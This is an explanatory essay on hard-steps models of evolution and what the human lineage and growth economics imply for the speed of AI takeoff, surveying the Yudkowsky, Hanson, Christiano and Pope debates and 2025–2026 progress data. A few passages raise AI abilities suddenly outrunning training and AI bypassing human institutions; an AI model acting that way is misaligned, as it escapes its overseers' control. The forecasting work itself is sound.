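The record of biological transitions is short and biased. Everyone who studies it lives on a planet where life began, grew complex and produced observers. Planets where one of the necessary changes never happened have nobody to record the failure. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only some situations allow anyone to observe them.

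The physicist Brandon Carter explains the effect with a mousetrap in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and mice or rats may be taking it. Someone sets a trap and catches a mouse. That would be evidence against rats if the trap could catch them too, but it can only catch mice. Similarly, life on Earth is no evidence that life is common, because we couldn't have found ourselves on a lifeless planet.

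### Carter's argument from the Sun's lifetime

Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and Carter put the Sun's lifetime at about 10 billion. Mutation and selection determine the first figure and nuclear physics determines the second, so the two could easily have differed by a factor of a million. Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve:

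- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then have appeared on a much younger Earth.
- **About the same as the Sun's lifetime.** This would be a coincidence between unrelated processes.
- **Much more than the Sun's lifetime.** Most planets then never produce intelligence. The few that do must produce it before their star fails, and will probably use up much of the available time.

Carter chose the last possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. He rejected the first because he found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but geologists have since proposed one.

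### The arithmetic of hard steps

Suppose that intelligence requires *n* steps in a fixed order. Each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. A step is hard if its expected waiting time, *τ*, is much longer than the period *T* for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that one hard step happens within a time *t* is about *t*/*τ*. For all *n* steps:

chance of finishing by time *t* ≈ *t*^*n* / (*n*! × *τ*₁ × *τ*₂ × … × *τ*ₙ)

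The chance therefore grows as *t*^*n*. With five steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times as likely, so most successes come late in the habitable period.

The formula also determines how the steps are spaced on planets that succeed. A hard step is about equally likely to happen in any million years of the window. Once we know that all the steps happened in time, their dates behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, which all have the same average length:

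expected gap between steps = expected time left after the last step = *T*/(*n* + 1)

On planets that complete every hard step in time, the expected gap between steps depends only on the number of steps and the length of the window. For five steps in 5.5 billion years, the gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. If each step had an expected wait of 100 billion years, about four planets in a billion would complete all five. Making one step a million times slower would make success a million times rarer, but the average dates of the steps on successful planets would stay the same.

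Hanson illustrates this with a burglar's problem, quoted in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about people who succeed. They open the two easy locks quickly but spend about a quarter of an hour on each of the other three, and the same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to evolution with many branching paths, though Aldous also warned against relying too much on simple models.

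The time left for life on Earth gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. In 1983 Carter thought that about half the Sun's lifetime was left, which suggested one hard step or at most two. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, so Carter raised the estimate to between four and eight in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) discusses a possible future of up to 1.86 billion years for life on land, which would lower the estimate to two or three steps under the same formula.

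### What the spacing can tell a forecaster

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed published lists of hard steps and took the five most popular candidates. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the predicted 0.92. The table compares their dates with the model's, for a window that opened 4.5 billion years ago and closes a billion years from now:

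| Candidate | Expected date if all five were hard | Approximate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 billion years ago | At least 3.7 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 billion years ago | Before 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.8 billion years ago | 1.8 billion years ago |
| Animals | 0.8 billion years ago | 0.6 billion years ago |
| Humans | 0.1 billion years from now | Present |

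The match is striking but weak as evidence. In the model, a single gap has a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion years, so dates spaced much less evenly would also have fitted. The observed gaps vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, which is more even than gaps between randomly placed points would usually be. Researchers' choice of steps may explain some of this evenness, because Hanson and others had already proposed even spacing as a test for candidate steps. The dates are also flexible. Carter's 2007 list puts photosynthesising bacteria at 3.5 billion years ago, more than a billion years before the latest date in the table.

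If the steps were hard, the length of these gaps would depend on how long Earth stays habitable and how many steps observers need, and hardly at all on how often such changes happen. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the gaps that a major biological change happens about every 0.8 billion years. On a typical planet, the next step would never come. The expected time left after the last step only estimates when the planet becomes uninhabitable, so it doesn't forecast the next transition either.

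The selection effect also applies only to the steps that led to us. We would not be here to look back unless they had all succeeded, but our existence doesn't depend on whether another transition follows. Past successes therefore don't show that the next transition is likely.

Even spacing also conflicts with the claim that transitions come ever faster. If five steps were hard, the chance that each of the four gaps between them was shorter than the one before would be 1 in 24. The gaps in the table don't shrink steadily either. In milestone lists that seem to accelerate, much of the pattern comes from recent entries such as farming and industry, which are very unlikely to be hard steps. If one of five hard steps has just happened, the chance that another fell within the previous 6 million years is about 0.5%. The recent acceleration may be real, but it can't continue a pattern among hard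 steps.

### How rare the steps may have been

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest quantitative case for hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and used the dates of the transitions to estimate how hard each step was, whereas earlier researchers had assumed the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. They started with a broad prior that treated every order of magnitude for the expected wait as equally likely, from the doubling time of a fast-growing bacterium up to 10 billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that observers can only see histories in which the steps finished in time.

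In a version with three steps (the origin of life, eukaryotes and intelligence), 27% of the initial probability was on rates that would give an Earth-like planet more than a 1% chance of intelligence. Including the dates reduced this to 0.2%. The dates count strongly against short expected waits, because eukaryotes and intelligence each took well over a billion years to appear. But they cannot rule out very long expected waits, because observers will always find that every step needed to produce them happened in time, however improbable it was.

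The estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends heavily on the longest expected wait allowed at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that capping each expected wait at about 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a 1 in 10 chance of evolving per planet. They consider such a cap unreasonable, because nobody knows how many rare accidents the origin of life required. Finding that a step had happened twice would be much more informative than revising its date. By their count, multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot have been extremely difficult.

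The *t*^*n* rule also creates a puzzle for the model. Small red stars last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. If their planets were equally suitable, four hard steps would be 1.6 billion (200⁴) times as likely to be completed there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes those planets bad for complex life. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) suggest instead that expanding civilisations will fill the universe before most later civilisations can evolve. Astronomers can test the first explanation much sooner than the second.

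### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues question whether any of the five steps was hard. They also object to treating the major evolutionary transitions as a list of hard steps because, as Herron pointed out, many of those transitions did not lead to humans. Only three of their five candidates are major transitions in the sense they use; photosynthesis and humans are the exceptions.

The main reason for calling the candidates improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other explanations:

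- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have made the same change and died out. *Paulinella*, the amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic bacterium, has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and vanished a billion years ago, their fossils would not reveal that the event had happened twice.
- **Occupied niches.** The first lineage to succeed may have left no room for another. Early photosynthesisers, for example, may have outcompeted rivals that were still developing the chemistry.
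- **Destroyed conditions.** Life probably needed air without oxygen in order to begin, and photosynthesis later filled the air with oxygen.

To explain why the steps came so late, Mills and colleagues propose a delay that Carter could not think of, in which each step had to wait for a suitable environment. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. Oxygen has reliably been that high for only the last 9% of Earth's history.

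Low oxygen explains well why there were no humans before 400 million years ago and no eukaryotes before about 2.2 billion years ago. But by some estimates there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. Low oxygen also cannot have delayed life or photosynthesis, since both arose without oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest other constraints for these two steps, such as hot oceans. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

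Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which land vertebrates could not evolve before oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates. More than 60% of the probability still went to rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. But a two-step model had about a third of its probability on such rates before the dates were considered, so the dates contributed less than the result suggests.

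Carter replies more directly that oxygen may have risen because of hard steps in biology. On this account, sexual reproduction sped up evolution, and more varied organisms left more carbon buried, which allowed oxygen to accumulate in the air. The dispute depends on whether high oxygen was bound to follow once photosynthesis existed. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen eventually rises, but accept that if the rise was unlikely, geological hard steps would remain. If Mills and colleagues are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich air on many old Earth-like planets.

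If this alternative is right, the timing of transitions depends on enabling conditions and doesn't follow a regular schedule. The past dates would show when Earth met each condition, so averaging the gaps between them would still be a poor way to predict the next transition. A forecaster would do better to ask what conditions the next transition needs and whether they are in place. Even then, the delay could be hard to predict. The first great rise in oxygen may have come about 100,000 years after photosynthesis evolved, or hundreds of millions of years after, depending on which reconstruction is correct.

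### Whether evolution makes intelligence look easy

The same selection effect weakens a popular argument about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Moravec compares human intelligence to birds, which proved that heavy things could fly before people built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom object that even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had happened there. Human existence shows that intelligence is possible, but it is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

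They then consider how much of the argument can be saved. One reply relies on the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand are created. Someone who follows the rule and knows only that they exist thinks a thousand is 100 times as likely as ten. The rule would make it overwhelmingly probable that intelligence evolves easily, and it would also undermine Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion. But it also makes an infinite universe certain as long as we give one any chance at all, which is a serious objection to using it here.

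A better reply is to use evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Any observers will find that their own lineage became intelligent, but they could exist without clever octopuses, crows or elephants. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines evolved memory and tool use. This suggests that evolving fairly capable brains from simple nervous systems was not extremely hard. It leaves open whether nervous systems were a fluke, and whether an octopus's brain could ever evolve into something like ours.

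Shulman and Bostrom also argue from the timing of hard steps that very likely at most one occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This makes a long series of lucky breaks in human evolution unlikely, but a single hard step could still be arbitrarily improbable. Human-level intelligence is also the only ability in this comparison that no other lineage has reached.

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, engineers might not have enough computing power to repeat the search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brains in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 10^16. Engineers could skip much of evolution's waste, but this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. AI research results since then, including solutions to open mathematical problems,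 are much better evidence of what engineers can build.

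## The human lineage as evidence about the speed of AI takeoff

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, which is recent compared with most of the biological transitions described above. Since then, humans have learned to talk, farm and fly to the Moon, while chimpanzees still live in small groups in the forest. Some people who expect a fast AI takeoff consider this their best precedent. Unlike Hanson's growth modes, it concerns ability rather than output, and it suggests that a fairly small change to a mind can make it vastly more powerful.

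Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff at length in late 2008. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, developed one side of that debate into an argument with four parts:

1. Evolution kept improving our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising pace, so later improvements were not much harder to find than earlier ones.
2. Better brains account for much of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements.
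3. Engineers can find such improvements more easily than evolution, which relies on random mutation and can't plan ahead.
4. An AI that redesigns itself becomes better at redesigning itself, whereas evolution never became a better designer as brains improved.

The fourth part turns steady progress into runaway progress. In Yudkowsky's example, human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on the chips they improved, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, with a *B* of 1. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure and expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But if progress was steady while the researchers' ability stayed constant, it should speed up once it also makes them more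 able.

Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to break through into very rapid growth, and he considers outcomes in between unlikely. After the breakthrough, reaching superintelligence might take years or seconds.

### Whether better brains became harder to evolve

By Yudkowsky's dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Named fossils are arbitrary markers, so Yudkowsky also relies on the growth of brain size, which looks steady or slightly accelerating.

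The mathematics of natural selection gives a further reason to doubt that returns fell sharply. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction *s*, then in a population of *N*:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years, to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. If improvements to the brain had become ten times less valuable, its evolution should have slowed greatly.

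However, these formulas measure the effect on reproduction, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring when rivals compete by outwitting one another or when mates prefer the cleverest. Selection on brains also probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend on them, so each unit of selection may have achieved somewhat less over time even if progress was steady. Yudkowsky accepts both points but thinks a steep decline is still unlikely. That seems right, though the record is much better evidence against sharply falling returns than for rising ones.

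The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that if a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with fewer cells, and more thinking brought little benefit, the brain should have shrunk to save energy. Instead, it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he infers that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it.

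This would follow if energy had stayed equally scarce, but fire made food easier to digest, and the extra energy could have enlarged the brain without any improvement in its wiring. Brain size also stopped increasing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so recent selection for size, at least, has not been strong.

### A scaled-up primate brain

*The human brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports, based on cell counts, that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Chimpanzees have about 28 billion, so humans have roughly three times as many, a little less than Yudkowsky's figure for volume. Primates pack their neurons more densely than rodents do, and a rodent brain would have to weigh more than 30 kilograms to hold 86 billion.

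These counts support the claim that a modest physical change preceded an enormous gain, and make it unlikely that people have a large new organ of thought. Yudkowsky thinks the gain came mostly from wiring rather than size, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, and merely enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain should not have taken millions of years. The counts can't confirm or refute this, because two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired very differently.

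Brain size alone is not enough to produce human abilities. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, though most are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The human case therefore doesn't show that tripling hardware generally produces a similar leap.

### Brains or culture

Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich dispute the second part of Yudkowsky's argument. They attribute human power mainly to accumulated culture and much less to individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the locals but lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up.

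The timing of growth supports this view. Brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before farming began. By Hanson's counts in IEEE Spectrum, about 17 of the human economy's 26 doublings came after farming began, and brains did not grow during that time. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genes changed up to a hundred times faster after farming began, but much of that change may have concerned traits such as skin colour and milk digestion. Larger brains may have made the later growth possible, but they can't explain its timing.

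Yudkowsky replies that culture needs capable learners. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. If people needed both better brains and culture, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Whether a gain of this size can happen again matters more for AI.

If the crucial change was becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, it might be a threshold that a lineage crosses only once. Yudkowsky suspects that humans are barely across it, because we must rebuild each skill in every student through years of teaching, whereas AI systems could copy skills exactly. But the first step may still have been the most valuable. Suppose that a population's progress depends on its size multiplied by the share of learning that its members pass on:

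| Population | Share passed on | Size × share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |

A thousand individuals who pass on a little outperform any number who pass on nothing, though even a thousand who pass on everything fall far behind a large population like ours. On these assumptions, perfect copying alone would not make a small group of AI systems more powerful than humanity. But a hundred million perfect copiers would score a hundred times as high as the people in the bottom row.

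In Hanson's scenario, factories speed up growth by adding computer copies of human brains. Yudkowsky thinks that larger, faster and above all better-designed minds would matter far more than a greater number of them. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The game is weaker evidence than it looks because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions while he played, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in a later note. Hanson replied to a draft of the 2013 paper that leaving better minds out of a formal model does not mean that their effects are negligible.

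### A target that evolution neglected

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, whose ideas about uploaded brains came to seem less relevant as machine learning advanced. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that chimpanzees are poor at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and a group's ability to accumulate technology was almost a side effect. Abilities that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, but AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

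Christiano also argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually has nearly as large an effect as the full version, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. On this view, an AI somewhat weaker than the best researchers would already change the world, and developers are unlikely to spend years building AI comparable to chimpanzees and then suddenly reach human level.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this argument into two questions. The first is whether a few simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether AI developers will consistently pursue the equivalent changes as soon as they become possible. The answer to the first is probably yes, given how little time evolution had to produce humans. The second is harder to answer because developers can pursue only the improvements they recognise. If they miss a simple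 and powerful one for years while the rest of the technology advances, its discovery could still cause a jump in AI capabilities.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky's reply starts from the same observation. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear reactors. Some small changes to a mind must therefore bring competence in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's argument explains why evolution reached such a change abruptly, but it doesn't show that developers will reach it gradually.

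Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small difference in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, but grows about 22,000-fold if they produce 1,001.

The comparison between humans and other apes is good evidence that smooth progress in design can lead to a sharp change in outcome. But the speed of the change also depends on how long each generation lasts. If every 1,000 neutrons in a chain reaction produce 1,001 in the next generation, the reaction takes nearly 700 generations to double. Neutrons get through that many generations very quickly, but if each generation were a month of training and testing a new AI model, doubling would take about 58 years. Yudkowsky expects the cycles to be short because an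 AI could rewrite its own code without waiting for new hardware. The speed of takeoff depends on whether he is right, and the comparison with apes provides no evidence about that.

### Culture as the removal of a bottleneck

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute coined the term "sharp left turn" for a point when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to extend far beyond its training. Soares accepts that human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes, and sees this as part of the precedent for AI. In his view, evolution produced a mind that then learned far faster than evolution could improve it, and AI training might do the same.

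Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump was so large because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost, a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in their genes carry over. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as it had through evolution.

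AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. They train many new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before that reusing the old work would save little. For example, if each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the latest one (1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9).

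Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data and train on it. Progress could accelerate sharply once AI contributes more to research than people do. But Pope expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture, and argues that developers can already study early forms of both processes.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes the claim that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts of AI when the evolutionary event in question has a known cause that doesn't apply to AI. Mowshowitz argues that this standard would force us to discard most arguments from reference classes. Pope answered that he was rejecting only two uses of evolution: as evidence for a sharp left turn in AI, and as a guide to other aspects of AI development once that first analogy had failed.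 This narrower position is easier to defend, because knowing what caused a past event is a good reason to check for the same cause before predicting that the event will recur.

It is less certain that Pope has identified the cause. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. Imitation conveys far less than language does, especially about why something works, but it still lets animals pass on some of what they learn. Culture may have taken off because our ancestors finally had something worth passing on, or because a particular habit made further habits possible. If so, we don't know whether a similar change is still to come in AI development.

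AI had a similar bottleneck when Pope wrote. GPT-4 could learn from a user during a conversation, but it did not retain what it learned for the next one. An efficient way for models to keep and share everything they learn in use could bring a large one-time gain. That gain would probably be smaller than Pope's factor for culture, because developers can already collect some of this experience and train the next model on it.

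### Where AI departs from the hominid path

AI systems have also gained abilities in the reverse order from our ancestors, who could see, move and plan long before they could talk. AI systems became fluent in language while they were still poor at many things any ape can do. This makes it hard to identify an "ape level" in AI development, and without one we can't say when the jump from ape to human should occur.

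In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, and says he would be astonished if it then took another 90 years to equal *Homo sapiens*. If that happened, he would conclude that the engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind. Language models fit that description fairly well. They learned much of what they can do from an enormous amount of human writing, so they began with a large share of the culture that our ancestors had to create.

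Other differences make AI easier to improve than a brain. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, run it on more machines and design the environment in which it learns. The birth canal limits how large a human skull can be at birth, and data centres have no such limit. Signals in electronic circuits also travel millions of times faster than signals in nerves. These are good reasons to expect AI to advance faster than hominids did, but they don't favour a sudden jump over rapid but continuous progress.

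### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements can test some of these predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) analysed OpenAI's record of this loss on the company's own code. Loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

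This result is evidence against the expectation that returns would diminish at the present level of ability. It is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that better minds need not become ever harder to build, Pope's expectation of an upturn as AI contributes more to research, and Christiano's expectation that progress will accelerate continuously. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability, since the same small fall in loss could accompany a large gain in what a model can do or hardly any.

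Evidence from AI's work on AI research separates the two sides better. Christiano argued in his 2018 post that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He didn't specify the interval, but Yudkowsky took him to mean years, and answered in 2021 that it might be a month, or even an hour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. The mediocre stage has therefore lasted at least seven months, which is longer than Yudkowsky suggested and favours Christiano. Yudkowsky could reply that people still choose the tasks and assemble the results, so the self-improvement he had in mind has not begun.

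Christiano also expected AI to pass slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. The evidence on this is mixed. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Progress on paid work has been slower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

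The puzzle scores look more like Yudkowsky's prediction and the freelance scores somewhat more like Christiano's, though the freelance scores also rise fast. A test score can rise suddenly even when ability improves steadily. If most of the test's problems are about equally hard, a system will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then solve most of them within a few months.

Christiano also expected AI to attract enormous investment and revenue before a takeoff, perhaps trillions of dollars a year, which Yudkowsky said his own model more or less prohibited. The $100 billion in yearly revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic is well short of trillions, but it is clearly a move toward Christiano's prediction. Ordinary growth in the world economy so far doesn't help decide between them, because Christiano expects a visible boom before the most powerful systems arrive, while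 Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its trend until an AI is strong enough to bypass human institutions altogether.

These results don't show whether brains or culture made humans powerful, because today's models gained from better designs and from human writing at the same time. They also don't test the central disagreement about takeoff, which is about what happens once AI contributes as much to AI research as people do. Christiano guessed in 2021 that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, and Yudkowsky thought the entire rise might be much shorter. Agents still failed more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so neither estimate has been tested yet.

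## Whether the causes of past accelerations apply to AI

Past accelerations support a forecast only if whatever caused them can operate again. Growth economists think the cause may be the loop described earlier, in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. They can ask whether AI would restart that loop instead of counting transitions or extending a curve.

According to Davidson, falling fertility broke the loop around 1880. AI could close it again, because firms can spend output on building more machine workers:

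| Period | What extra output brings | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, and so more ideas | Accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people with fewer children | Roughly steady |
| With AI that can replace workers | More AI systems, and so more ideas | Accelerates |

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Factories and computers are accumulable, but labour no longer is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore expect AI to affect growth differently from electricity or cars, which made workers more productive but could not increase their number. AI that could do nearly any job would let investment increase the supply of labour, the most important input.

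The evidence that this loop drove past growth is suggestive. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times. But Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking. Davidson says that most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. If that research is right, restoring the loop might do less than the table suggests.

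### Returns above and below one

Erdil and Besiroglu show what the loop requires with a simple model of a fully automated economy:

output = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*

*A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital, including the machines that do the work, and *R* is spending on research. The exponent *β* determines how much output rises with capital, *λ* determines how much extra spending speeds up research, and *φ* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

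If research spending doubles permanently, technology can rise by a factor of 2^(*λ*/*φ*) before its growth falls back to the old rate. Estimates of American research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply a *λ*/*φ* of about 0.32, so doubling research spending eventually raises technology by about 25%. If capital doubles too, output rises by a factor of 2^(*β* + 0.32).

When *β* is above 0.68, *β* + 0.32 is above 1, and doubling the inputs more than doubles output. The economy then has proportionally more to invest in the next round, so growth accelerates. When *β* is below 0.68, each round leaves proportionally less to invest, so growth slows.

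Capital earns roughly a third of income today, which suggests a *β* of about 0.33 while the number of workers is fixed, and a sum of 0.65. If machines did all the work, building a second copy of every factory and its machine workers would double output, so *β* would be about 1 and the sum 1.32. A simplified version with a single input shows the difference. The input's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to the power of the sum minus 1, and here it starts at 3% a year:

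| Sum of returns | After one doubling of the input | After five doublings | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.32 | 3.7% | 9% | 28% |

Unlike growth in the top row, growth in the real economy has not faded, probably because a growing population kept adding workers and researchers. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to this explanation of the steady growth since 1900. It implies that economic growth will slow this century as population growth slows, unless something such as AI makes up for the shortfall in workers and researchers.

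Even in the bottom row, the input's growth rate would take more than 90 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Returns above one can explain why growth would accelerate, but a rapid change requires machine workers to multiply quickly from the start.

### What a machine worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore make a separate calculation that assumes no new technology at all. The workforce grows only because people invest in more AI systems. With figures for the American economy, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

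cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. To estimate the cost of an AI worker, they assume that it needs as much computation as a human brain, which one estimate puts at 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, each worker would cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, similar to past saving rates in Western countries.

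The result depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. If a brain performs 10^16 operations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and the extra demand for chips could raise their price. By the same estimates, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million such workers.

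### Ideas that get harder to find

Samuel Hammond objects in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that research faces strongly diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

The figure of 0.32 already accounts for this decline. If the number of AI researchers doubled every two or three years, research effort would grow much faster than ideas become harder to find. Hammond replies that the figure would drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. At zero, growth would keep accelerating only if *β* alone exceeded 1. Such a drift is possible, since Bloom and colleagues measured research by a limited number of people, not by a very large number of machines. But it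 would not prevent a period of explosive growth, because the calculation based on the cost of AI workers doesn't require new ideas.

Diminishing returns might also be the reason growth stopped accelerating, in which case AI workers would not restore the old pattern. Davidson concluded that falling fertility was probably the main cause. In several growth models, growth would have accelerated in the 20th century, despite that century's diminishing returns, if extra output had still led to extra people. This conclusion depends on how much production relies on land. With a *β* of two thirds, as in the earlier example of Kremer's farming economy, the sum is 0.99, just too low for acceleration. A modern economy relies much less on land, so Davidson's conclusion is more plausible for the 20th century than for the distant past.

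*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) applies the same objection to the intelligence of AI systems. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies spent far more on research.

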